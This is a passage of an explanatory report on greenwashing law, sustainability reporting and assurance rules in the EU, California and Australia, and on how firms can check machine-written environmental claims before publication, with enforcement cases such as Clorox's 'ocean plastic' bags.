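"Cuts carbon emissions by 12%" is as misleading here as in the United States, even though it doesn't depend on offsets. The narrower American version, which covers only manufacturing, should be lawful if the study is sound. The Commission's guidance allows a claim of reduced CO2 impact from real improvements in production, as long as the details appear clearly on the same medium. The maker should first check that the new formula doesn't need hotter water, because emissions from heating water at home could cancel out the factory saving and still make the claim misleading.

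The claim "Tests show it biodegrades in 28 days" fails in Europe too, because the maker has no evidence to give an authority that asks for it. The wording "contains surfactants that biodegrade within 28 days" would probably be true, but EU law already requires the surfactants (the main cleaning agents) in household detergents to pass a biodegradability test, which normally lasts 28 days. Presenting this as an advantage of the maker's own product would breach the ban on advertising legal requirements as special features.

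The claim "Carbon neutral by 2030" fails because the maker has no plan, no targets and no independent expert. Neither this phrase nor the softer "we aim to be" version should appear until the plan exists and an expert has begun to check it. If the plan relies on offsets, the maker must also make clear that the goal applies to the company, because it could never lawfully call the detergent carbon neutral on the basis of offsets.

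## Mandatory sustainability reports and their assurance

In a sustainability report required by law, a company must disclose certain facts as well as delete unsupported phrases. If the detergent maker's emissions rose last year, it has to report the rise even if the model's draft leaves it out.

A reporting standard sets the topics a firm must cover and often how it calculates the figures, so the firm can't replace an unfavorable measure with a flattering one. The firm must disclose harm as well as progress. In the European Union and Australia, directors are also responsible for the report's contents.

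### True statements that leave out bad news

Suppose a pipe at the maker's factory leaked solvent into a river in March, and the maker replaced it in April. An employee asks a model to summarise the year's environmental performance, and the draft mentions the new pipe but not the leak. If the leak was material, the maker breaches the standard by publishing the draft, even though everything in it is true.

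The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes reporting standards for the benefit of investors, treats information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence their decisions. The European standards also require a company to report its significant effects on people and the environment, so a leak too small to interest investors could still belong in a European report.

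The ISSB's general standard, IFRS S1, also requires neutrality. A firm may not select or emphasise facts to make itself look better, and if it describes a target, it must also cover what could prevent it from getting there. "Carbon neutral by 2030" would therefore be incomplete on its own, even if the firm had a plan.

To find a factory leak that the draft omits, someone has to go through the standard's requirements and the factory's incident log and look for each item in the draft. Checking the draft's sentences against the evidence file won't reveal the omission.

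### The European Union after the Omnibus changes

The EU's 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) originally covered most companies with more than 250 employees. In early 2026 the EU narrowed its scope with an amending directive, Omnibus I. A company now has to report only if it has a net turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees on average, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

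The first group, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, reported in 2025 on their 2024 data. Member states may exempt those now below the thresholds from the reports due in 2026 and 2027, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive Published*. The second group will first report in 2028, on financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, so it must start keeping records within weeks. Non-EU parent companies are covered if they have more than €450 million in EU turnover and an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million in turnover. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* reports that member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the changes into national law.

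These companies follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. The Commission finalised a revised version on 3 July 2026, according to BDO Malta's *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs and on voluntary standard*, and XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that it has become law. Among other changes, the Commission clarified that a company need not meet each reader's specific information needs.

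The revised standards let companies postpone some disclosures, but companies must still report on any topic they have judged material. According to *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards*, by the Luxembourg law firm Arendt, a company must at least name the topic and describe its strategy, targets, policies, actions and relevant metrics. If an employee tells a model to "leave out biodiversity this year, we're using the phase-in", the model may leave out more than the standards allow.

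Omnibus I also limits the information that reporting companies can demand from smaller suppliers and business customers in their value chains. This spares small suppliers many questionnaires, but large companies will have to estimate more, and a language model can easily fill gaps in their data with plausible numbers.

### California's two laws

California's SB 253 applies to American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state. The amended text, in the California Legislature's *AB 154* (2025), requires them to measure their emissions according to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used accounting method. Starting in 2026, they must report direct emissions (Scope 1) and emissions from purchased energy (Scope 2). Starting in 2027, they must also report other indirect emissions (Scope 3), such as those from making a detergent's ingredients or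 heating the water for a wash. The maximum penalty is $500,000 per reporting year.

A second law, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks.

On 9 November 2026, a divided federal appeals court allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting to go ahead but found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate freedom of speech. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups brought the case (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court was deciding only whether to block the laws while the case continues, so its findings are not final.

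The court treated a company's disclosures about its own emissions as factual commercial information. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's statement that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". Scope 3 emissions come from other businesses and people, so a company has to collect their data or use proxies such as industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court thought neither approach was accurate enough to justify the requirement. The court objected to SB 261 because predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations are matters of judgment.

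California had also argued that the laws would prevent misleading green advertising. The court rejected this because the state had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. A state with better evidence could try the argument again.

The trial court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 provisions. The law has a severability clause, which favours keeping the rest, but WilmerHale warns that the whole law could still be struck down.

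The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November, the day after the ruling. The state's Air Resources Board accepted reports without assurance and let companies that weren't collecting data in December 2024 send a letter explaining this, according to its *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026). Companies could also submit an existing annual report, so a voluntary report drafted with a chatbot could have become a legal filing without any changes.

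The United States has no federal sustainability reporting mandate in force. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule for listed companies in March 2024, suspended it a month later because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it in March 2025. That September, an appeals court put the lawsuits on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again. ESG Today's *U.S. Court Pauses Implementation of California Climate Reporting Law* described the rule as increasingly unlikely to be implemented. General securities law still prohibits listed companies from misleading investors.

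### The ISSB standards in Australia

The ISSB published a general standard, IFRS S1, and a climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023. They bind companies only where a government adopts them. Australia made its version of the climate standard compulsory but left the general one voluntary. The climate requirement applied first to the largest companies, for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. A second group of somewhat smaller companies followed from 1 July 2026, and the 2024 law set July 2027 for a third.

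An Australian company has to describe its governance, strategy, risk management, emissions and targets. It must also assess how its business would cope in at least two climate scenarios, one with 1.5 degrees of warming and one with much greater warming. A language model can write a convincing scenario analysis in seconds for a company that hasn't analysed anything. The text might contain no false numbers, but it would falsely imply that the company had done the analysis.

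### Approval by directors

EU law makes the members of a company's management and supervisory bodies collectively responsible for its management report, which includes the sustainability report. At listed companies, named individuals must also state that, to the best of their knowledge, the report follows the standards. California's SB 253 has no similar requirement for directors.

Australian directors sign a declaration about their company's sustainability report. For financial years beginning before 2028, they declare that the company has taken reasonable steps to comply with the law. For later years, they must declare that the report complies.

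The Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011) suggests how courts might treat a director who approves a machine-written report without reading it. The directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that listed well over a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and outside accountants. The court held that directors must read and understand the accounts and may not delegate this entirely. The case was about financial accounts, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a narrative that a layperson can follow. A director can't be expected to recalculate emissions, but should notice if the report omits a solvent leak that the board discussed.

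### One emissions figure from meter to report

Suppose the detergent maker's main factory used 8,500 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 8,000 in 2025. To calculate the emissions, the maker multiplies each year's figure by an emission factor, the average emissions per megawatt-hour on the local grid. If the factor fell from 0.40 to 0.38 tonnes because the grid became cleaner, the factory's Scope 2 emissions fell from 3,400 to 3,040 tonnes, about 11%.

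The model then writes, "Our energy-saving programme cut emissions by 11%." The percentage matches the calculation, but the sentence wrongly credits the programme with the whole fall. If the grid had not changed, emissions would have fallen by 200 tonnes, or about 6%. The rest of the fall is due to the power companies. The word "emissions" also suggests that the figure covers all sources across the company, when it covers only purchased electricity at one factory.

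| Step | Record | How a model could change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | Monthly readings and electricity bills | It fills in a missing month with a typical number |
| Calculation | Spreadsheet with the emission factor and its source | It confuses units, or uses a factor for another region or year |
| Draft sentence | The draft and the figures given to the model | It adds a cause, or drops "Scope 2" or the name of the factory |
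| Approval | Board papers and minutes | It summarises the report for directors without the caveats |
| Assurance | The assurer's working papers and signed conclusion | It rewrites the text after the assurer has finished |

A language model can easily drop the source of an emission factor when it rewrites a paragraph to be more readable. For 2026, CARB lets companies use an official American dataset for 2023, an independently published one for 2024 or another credible source, and encourages them to identify their choice. Two honest companies can therefore calculate different emissions from the same meter reading. If a company changes datasets between years, part of any fall it reports may come from the change of method, and readers need the dataset's name to notice this.

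Renewable energy certificates cause a similar problem. A company that buys enough of them can report zero Scope 2 emissions under the "market-based" method, while its "location-based" figure, which uses the grid's average emissions, stays at 3,040 tonnes. Both figures are legitimate if labelled. Without the labels, a model could write that the factory "runs without carbon emissions", which neither figure supports.

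### Limited and reasonable assurance

In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer mainly asks questions and looks for figures that seem out of line. It then states that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. In a reasonable assurance engagement, which resembles a financial audit, the assurer tests more of the underlying records, and usually the firm's controls, before giving a positive opinion that the report follows the standard in all material respects.

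An assurer giving limited assurance on the 3,040 tonnes might ask how the maker calculated the figure and compare the electricity use with the amount of detergent produced. For reasonable assurance, the assurer would probably also trace a sample of readings to electricity bills and test how the maker controls changes to the spreadsheet.

The difference matters for fabricated figures because they tend to look normal. If the December reading is missing and a model fills in 650 megawatt-hours, close to the other months, a comparison between months would probably not flag it, because that test is designed to find unusual numbers. Asking for the December bill would expose it. An assurer can also ask for a bill in a limited engagement, but is less likely to.

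The CSRD requires limited assurance, and the EU has dropped its plan to move to reasonable assurance. SB 253 requires limited assurance from 2026 and reasonable assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2030, though CARB isn't enforcing the limited assurance requirement in the first year. Australia requires limited assurance of selected parts of the report at first, and is due to require reasonable assurance of the whole report for financial years beginning from July 2030.

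The main international standard for assuring sustainability reports is ISSA 5000, published in 2024 by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It covers both limited and reasonable assurance and works with any suitable reporting framework. Practitioners who aren't accountants can use it if they meet equivalent rules on ethics and quality. It applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though assurers may use it earlier. Australia has adopted its own version.

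The EU still lacks a common standard for limited assurance. The Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt one, and until then assurers can use guidelines that European audit regulators issued in September 2024. According to the text of Omnibus I on EUR-Lex, companies have complained about how assurers work, and the lack of a common standard contributes to the problem. Two assurers might therefore reasonably demand different amounts of evidence for the same sentence.

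### What assurers check in narrative text

Under ISSA 5000, a misstatement can be a qualitative statement or an omission as well as a wrong number, so an assurer who learns of the solvent leak has to consider whether the report should mention it. To check the claim "we have installed heat pumps at twelve factories", the assurer could ask for invoices or visit a site. If the company promises carbon neutrality by 2030, the assurer can examine whether a plan exists, the assumptions behind it and whether the report describes it fairly.

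An assurer concentrates on disclosures where a material error is most likely rather than verifying every sentence, so it may never test a small invented claim about staff volunteering. Vague praise is also hard to test because the assurer first has to decide what it means. The firm should remove any statement that can't be measured or evaluated, or keep it clearly apart from the assured text.

The scope of the engagement matters at least as much as the level of assurance. SB 253 requires assurance of the emissions disclosure, so the assurer of the 3,040-tonne figure may have no duty to examine a separate section about the energy-saving programme. The CSRD requires assurance of the whole sustainability statement, including its narrative, but a chief executive's letter elsewhere in the annual report usually falls outside that assurance. Under ISSA 5000, the assurer reads such material for serious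 inconsistencies with the assured information but doesn't gather evidence for each claim in it.

A firm that advertises its report as "independently assured" may mislead readers about which statements the assurer checked. Copying an assured figure onto a detergent bottle may do the same. The assurer's work is evidence that the factory emitted 3,040 tonnes, but it doesn't cover the label's claims about the detergent.

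### Guidance on reports drafted with AI

Standard setters and audit regulators have given companies little specific guidance on drafting reports with AI. Neither IFRS S1 nor SB 253 has separate rules for machine-written text, so a firm is as responsible for it as for any other text. Regulators have paid more attention to auditors' tools. In June 2025, for example, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on how audit firms should document their AI tools.

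The most relevant rule for people who prepare reports is in the accounting profession's international ethics code. Since revisions in 2023, the code has required accountants who work in companies to use professional judgment about what steps to take before they rely on the output of technology. They must also not present information in a misleading way. An accountant who pastes a model's paragraph into a report without checking it against the data would have trouble meeting that standard. But the code binds only accountants whose professional bodies have adopted it, and communications staff or environmental specialists write many sustainability reports.

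ISSA 5000 offers some indirect help by requiring the assurer to understand how the firm produces its information. An assurer who knows that a language model drafted the narrative can check more closely for omitted caveats and invented achievements. This is much easier if the firm keeps the drafts and the data it gave the model.

### Safe harbours and invented figures

Reporting standards permit estimates because firms can't measure everything. If the December meter reading is missing, the maker could use the average of November and January, explain the method and state how uncertain the result is. The model's figure of 650 megawatt-hours might happen to be just as accurate, but the maker couldn't explain where it came from.

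Some laws also contain safe harbours, which protect firms from certain kinds of liability if a statement is wrong. They mostly cover forecasts and information from others, because honest firms often get these wrong.

Under SB 253, a company faces no penalty for a misstatement about Scope 3 emissions if it had a reasonable basis and acted in good faith. An invented figure has no basis, so this protection wouldn't cover it. However, another clause limits penalties for Scope 3 reporting between 2027 and 2030 to companies that fail to file. Read literally, that clause would protect a company that filed an invented figure in those years, though CARB might argue that an invented number isn't a report. The question is theoretical while the Scope 3 requirement is blocked, and the clause doesn't protect against claims under other laws.

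Australia temporarily protects companies from private lawsuits over statements about Scope 3 emissions, scenario analysis or transition plans that they make in their sustainability reports to comply with the standard. The protection applies to financial years beginning between 2025 and 2027, and in the first of those years it also covered other forward-looking statements about climate. It does not depend on the quality of the company's evidence, so it could stop a shareholder from suing over a Scope 3 figure that a model made up. The regulator and prosecutors can still bring cases. The company generally loses the protection if it repeats the statement voluntarily, for instance in an advertisement.

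American securities law has a broader safe harbour for forecasts by listed companies. It protects them against private lawsuits if they identify a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, the investor must prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. If a model invents "we expect to halve our emissions by 2030" and nobody checks whether there is a plan, the investor may be unable to prove that anyone knew the forecast was baseless, so the company could benefit from not checking. The safe harbour does not apply to SEC enforcement, or to an FTC case over the same sentence in an advertisement.

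None of these safe harbours would protect the invented December reading, because it concerns the past and the maker's own Scope 2 emissions, and the maker could have checked it by asking its electricity supplier for the bill.

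## Checking machine-written claims before publication

An employee can compare the model's finished text for one detergent label with the evidence file in an afternoon. A retailer with a million product pages needs software to do most of this checking, and the software also makes mistakes.

### Six steps from draft to record

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the model only an approved evidence file | Claims taken from outdated or unapproved documents | Claims recalled from training; misreadings of the file |
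| 2. Split the draft into single claims | One wrong detail in a mostly accurate passage | Omissions; messages that two sentences or a picture convey together |
| 3. Match each claim to a dated document | Claims with no document, such as the 28-day test | Errors in the document |
| 4. Compare scope and qualifications | "Made from recycled plastic" when half the bottle is not | Limits that the document doesn't mention |
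| 5. Send doubtful claims to a person | Errors that take knowledge of the product or the law to spot | Errors in claims that nobody flagged |
| 6. Store the record | Published claims whose evidence has since changed | Anything the earlier steps let through |

A model limited to a file can still misread it. For *ESG-Bench*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 270 questions from 94 sustainability reports and give a page number for each answer. Reviewers judged 46.7% of the answers correct, 34.8% incomplete and 15.6% fabricated. In the other 3%, the model overlooked information in the report. The researchers varied the phrasing of the questions to provoke errors, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models should do better on ordinary requests. The incomplete answers may matter most to an advertiser, because the missing detail can be the qualification that made a claim true.

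Splitting the draft helps because a single wrong detail is easy to overlook in an otherwise correct passage. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that breaks a claim into parts and has two or three models from different providers check each part. In a test on summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while one of its models caught 21 when reading each summary as a whole.

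Splitting a draft into individual claims and checking each one does not reveal omissions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) finds that scoring a text only on the accuracy of its statements rewards models for saying less. A sustainability report that omits a solvent leak could get full marks, so the firm also needs a list of facts that the text must contain.

Software can compare numbers more easily than meanings. *VERITYGATE* (2026) tested machine-written accounts of structured data with four checks and let the models correct their mistakes once. For a Claude Sonnet model, this removed almost all the errors in numbers and names. The 841 claims that still failed all broke rules on what type of claim the model could make. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test built from real environmental enforcement cases, found that models apply explicit rules well but are unreliable at linking pieces of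 evidence and noticing contradictions.

A firm can help software compare a claim's scope with that of its supporting documents by recording each document's limits as separate entries. For the emissions study, these would be "manufacturing only", "per wash" and "compared with the 2022 formula". A program can then check whether the claim includes all three.

The stored record should contain the published wording, the version of the document, the result of the check, the reviewer's name and the date. The date matters most in the United States, where the evidence must come before the claim. If the detergent's formula changes, the maker can also use the record to find every page that relies on the old study.

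### Real citations that fail to support the sentence

A model that cites a document for each claim makes it easier to match claims to evidence, but the citation proves little until someone reads the document. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC, 2026) tested 14 models that answered research questions using web searches and cited their sources. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were about the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

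These figures may be somewhat harsh because another model judged the support and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is large. A model might cite a real study of how surfactants biodegrade to support a claim about the whole detergent, and an employee who glances at the title will think the study fits.

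When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A firm's own documents differ from the open web, but this result is a reason to give the model the file for one product rather than the whole archive.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can recall an answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to support it. Researchers call such a citation unfaithful, but it is harmless for an advertiser as long as someone confirms that the document supports the claim.

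A supported claim can also be false. *PageRecall* (2026) tested answers drawn from scientific papers and found almost no connection between whether the cited paper supported an answer and whether the answer was right. Withholding every unsupported answer cut accuracy from 90% to 54%, because many of those answers were correct and the test counted a blank as wrong. An advertiser should accept that loss, since it shouldn't publish even a true claim without evidence. The result is also a reason to check the evidence file for errors. If somebody typed 50% instead of 15% into the bottle record, the checker will approve the wrong figure on every page.

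### Detecting vague language

Much of the software described as detecting greenwashing examines how a company writes without verifying what it did. Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, trained models to label actions in sustainability reports as implemented, planned or indeterminate. The indeterminate label is meant to catch hedging. The National University of Singapore gives an example from the same dataset, in which a company says that "where possible" it has implemented measures to monitor its water use.

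The sentence "we have installed heat pumps at twelve factories" would count as implemented even if the company had installed none. Fabricated claims are often specific, so a detector of vague language may rate them above an honest, qualified sentence. A firm that uses its model to rewrite everything the detector flags could end up with fewer vague sentences and more invented facts.

*DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also classifies wording. The system extracts environmental terms from 9,369 Chinese annual reports and labels each as referring to real improvements or as merely symbolic. It can search the web for context, so it depends less on the company's own text.

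*EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to verifying facts. It uses a database built from 37 corporate sustainability reports. For each claim about a company, the system retrieves related entries and passages, and a language model then either judges whether the claim is greenwashing or declines to answer.

The table compares each system's results with those of the same model without the added method. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a system mislabels or overlooks statements.

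| System | Test data | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, with the T5 model | Statements on topics absent from training | F1 of 49 | F1 of 45 |
| Xu and colleagues | 500 terms in context, labelled by students | F1 of about 90 | Lower without web search |
| Kaoukis and colleagues, real claims | 51 claims | Judged 76% of claims, 92% of them correctly | Judged 31%, all correctly |
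| Kaoukis and colleagues, generated claims | 620 claims | Judged 75% of claims, 84% of them correctly | Judged 20%, 94% of them correctly |

The T5 model scored 68 on topics it had seen in training, so a firm that starts reporting on a new subject should expect worse results. With the method from Braun and colleagues, the average score on unseen topics fell for four of the five larger models, although the researchers say the method improves larger models without harming their performance on those topics.

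EmeraldMind's baseline made few errors because it left most claims unanswered. It gave verdicts on 121 of the 620 generated claims, and 7 were wrong. With the company documents, the system gave 463 verdicts, of which 75 were wrong. Kaoukis and colleagues don't report separately how often it wrongly flagged an honest company, which is the error a firm's reviewers would notice most. A language model wrote and labelled the 620 claims from news articles, so part of the score may reflect agreement between models.

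Good test data is scarce. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, reviewed 61 studies and found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases. The 51 real claims come from GreenClaims, a small collection based on news reports and regulators' records. Software recognises climate topics almost perfectly, and a simple list of keywords often does nearly as well. Separating specific commitments from vague ones remains hard, partly because the people who label the examples disagree.

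### Checking a claim against a document

Researchers have much more data on whether a given text supports a given statement. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks software on this task, currently using 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each checker's score is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing would score about 50%.

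GauntletScore scored 79.5 in November 2026, matching the best published result. It accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its models working alone accepted 89.1% of supported claims but caught only 66.6% of unsupported ones. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. On one set of questions written by experts, GauntletScore accepted only about 60% of supported claims and caught about the same share of unsupported ones.

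Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and how the system works is secret. However, they froze the system before the test, ran the test once and published every verdict, so others can check the score. The test doesn't show how well GauntletScore would do on advertisements.

Even good checkers disagree about which claims to flag. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same machine-written scientific answers. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. In pairwise comparisons of three of the checkers, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another had flagged. A reported error rate of 3% is therefore hard to interpret unless the firm names the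 checker and its settings.

Goo and colleagues also show how to set a checker to catch a chosen share of errors. The firm collects claims that people have labelled unsupported, and the checker scores how well the document supports each one. With 99 of these examples and a target of 90%, the firm takes the 90th-lowest score and flags every new claim that scores the same or lower. This should catch at least 90% of new errors on average, provided they resemble the examples.

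Goo and colleagues set a threshold for flagging claims using easy examples, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. This threshold caught 90% of similar errors but only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on the right subject but didn't support the claim. A firm should therefore set its threshold using its own past mistakes, especially missing qualifications, and accept that this will produce more flags.

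Automated fact-checking results on general claims may not carry over to environmental ones. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no special training was right 64% of the time on one general test and 24% on climate claims.

### What 100,000 claims mean for reviewers

Suppose a retailer checks 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are unsupported. Its checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore finds 1,800 unsupported claims, misses 200 and raises 4,900 false alarms. About 27% of its 6,700 flags are correct.

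The checker's error rates are low, but supported claims outnumber unsupported ones 49 to 1, so it flags more supported claims by mistake than unsupported claims correctly. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 560 hours on the queue, about 410 of them on claims with nothing wrong. Reading all 100,000 claims at the same speed would take more than 8,000 hours, so the checker still saves most of the reviewers' time.

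| Checker and claims | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, 2% unsupported | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Same checker, 20% unsupported | 18,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| GauntletScore's average rates, 2% unsupported | 1,544 | 456 | 17,738 | 8% |

At GauntletScore's measured rates, reviewers would find about one real error in every 12 flags, although its performance on a retailer's catalogue could be better or worse. The middle row implies that if the retailer switches to a model that makes fewer errors, each flag becomes less likely to be correct, and reviewers have more reason to stop taking flags seriously.

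Hobbs and Hinson argue that false alarms teach people to ignore a checker. This is their opinion, not an experimental result. If false alarms led reviewers in the first example to approve a fifth of the correctly flagged claims, another 360 unsupported claims would be published, bringing the total to 560.

The retailer can shorten the review queue without making the checker less strict. Reviewers need to assess a sentence that appears on 3,000 pages only once if all those products share the same evidence. They can also start with claims about health, safety or test results, where a mistake does more damage or the law requires more evidence.

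### Commercial checking tools

In November 2026 Deloitte launched Green Claim Navigator, which uses AI to check environmental claims on websites, packaging and reports. Segal (2026) reports in *Deloitte Launches New Solution to Help Companies Avoid Greenwashing* that the tool compares each claim with the relevant regulations, suggests rewrites and tracks changes in the law. A Deloitte executive spoke of "a proven and tested technology", but the article gives no error rates.

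A buyer should treat that phrase like any other claim about tests and ask for the results. The useful figures are the share of unsupported claims the tool catches and the share of supported claims it wrongly flags. The test should use claims like the buyer's own, labeled by people who had the evidence. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because in the retailer's example, where 98% of claims are supported, a tool that approved everything would be 98% accurate but would catch no unsupported claims.

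The buyer also needs to know what the tool compares the claims with. "Bottle made with 50% recycled plastic by weight, excluding cap" satisfies the rules on wording even if the real figure is 30%, and the tool can catch that error only by checking the claim against the bottle record. A suggested rewrite is a new machine-written claim and has to go through the same checks as the original.

### The limits of human review

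People may trust a sentence because it reads well, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages can create a "false sense of trust", but they didn't test readers. The Auckland experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its students had no records to check the text against. A direct test would give reviewers an evidence file and present the same errors in both polished and clumsy prose.

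Careful reviewers also disagree. In the ESG-Bench study, pairs of doctoral-level students with relevant expertise compared GPT-4o's answers with the reports. Their agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across three groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disputes. A second opinion on every claim would be too expensive for most firms, but they could afford one for claims about health or safety.

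The layout of the review task probably affects how carefully people check claims. A reviewer who sees a finished page and an "approve" button can approve it after judging only the style. If the reviewer instead sees one claim beside the relevant source passage and has to mark the words that support it, approving without reading takes more effort. Someone still has to read the whole page afterwards to check for implied claims.

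A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the queue. If they find 70 out of 100 planted errors, this suggests they miss roughly 30% of real ones, as long as the planted errors are equally hard to spot. The firm must then remove all 100 before publication.

### Claims that nobody reads first

A shopping assistant may reword product statements for each customer, even if the firm approved them in advance. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes how models adapt a fixed slogan or product claim to a user's conversation.

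An automatic checker can check an assistant's answers before customers see them, but no person then reviews the answers it flags. The assistant has to withhold each flagged answer or replace it with a fixed reply. If the 100,000 claims in the retailer's example were live answers, the assistant would withhold 4,900 supported ones, and customers would still receive 200 unsupported ones.

The firm could set a stricter rule and show an answer only if two fast checkers both confidently accept it. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two models both confidently accepted 5,911 of the 29,320 claims, and 74 of those 5,911 were unsupported. An assistant that followed this rule would make few errors, but it would leave most questions about the product unanswered. For those, it could show the approved statement word for word or pass the customer to an employee.

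The firm can estimate the remaining error rate by checking a random sample of transcripts against the evidence file. The customers in the sample have already received their answers by then, but if the same error recurs, the firm can block that answer and send a correction to everyone who received it.

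## How firms have been held liable for unsupported and machine-written claims

A firm that publishes an unsupported claim is usually liable for it, even if nobody there meant to mislead. The recent greenwashing cases below are examples. No regulator attributed the claims in them to a language model, but a model could have made most of the same mistakes.

| Case | Claim | What was missing | Penalty | Role of intent |
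|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clorox, Australia, 2025 | Rubbish bags made of "50% ocean plastic" | Any plastic collected from the sea | A$8.25 million | Not needed for liability, but relevant to the penalty |
| Shein, Italy, 2025 | "Circular" production, green garments, emissions targets | Fibre percentages, details and realistic plans | €1 million | Not among the listed criteria for the penalty |
| Shein, France, 2025 | A 25% cut in emissions, alongside false discounts | Documents supporting the cut | €40 million for both | Settled |
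| DWS, Germany, 2025 | "Leader" in sustainable investment | Business practices to match | €25 million | Negligence was enough |
| Vanguard, Australia, 2024 | An ethically screened bond fund | Screening for about 74% of the fund by value | A$12.9 million | Not needed for liability |
| Keurig, Canada, 2022 | Recyclable coffee pods | Recycling programmes that took them in most provinces | C$3 million | Settled |

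### How "ocean bound" became "ocean plastic"

Clorox Australia sold Glad rubbish bags labelled "50% Ocean Plastic Recycled". *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Clorox Australia Pty Limited* (Federal Court of Australia, 2025) traces the phrase to a supplier, Oceanworks, which used "ocean plastic" for several categories of waste, only some of which came from the sea. Clorox bought the "ocean bound" category, which came from Indonesian communities without formal waste collection, up to 50 kilometres from the shore.

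A language model could easily make this mistake. If the supplier's data sheet used both terms, the model might well use the shorter, more striking one in a headline. An employee who checked the headline against the supplier's website would find it supported, because Oceanworks did call this material "ocean plastic", but shoppers understood the term differently from the supplier.

The back of the packet explained in small print where the plastic came from, and Clorox later added "Ocean Bound" to the front in smaller type than the headline. Clorox and the regulator, the ACCC, agreed that neither statement had corrected the impression the headline gave. In *Clorox ordered to pay $8.25m in penalties for misleading ocean plastic claims*, the ACCC said the company had given "insufficient consideration to what 'ocean plastic' meant to an ordinary consumer".

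Clorox knew before launching its bags that they contained no plastic from the sea. At least two senior managers wanted the front of the packet to say "ocean bound". The company agreed to the change but launched with the original packaging because repacking the bags would have caused a delay.

The court could hold Clorox liable without finding that it had intended to mislead anyone. Intent affected only the penalty, which also depended on factors such as the role of senior managers, the company's compliance culture and its cooperation. The judge accepted that the case was not among the most serious because Clorox had believed the bags would help reduce plastic in the ocean, but the involvement of senior managers counted against the company.

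How the court counted breaches matters for firms that publish at scale. Clorox admitted making the claim each time it supplied a packet or a shopper saw one, more than 2.2 million times in total. Each breach carried a maximum penalty of at least A$10 million, or at least A$50 million from November 2022, so the theoretical total was too large to be useful. The company and the regulator instead grouped the breaches into three courses of conduct, one for each type of packaging, and the court approved the penalty they proposed.

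If a model put the same false sentence on a million product pages, a court could probably group the breaches in a similar way. Grouping them would be harder if the model made up a different false claim for each page, though the firm could argue that they all resulted from one decision to publish without checking.

### Shein's translations and targets in Italy

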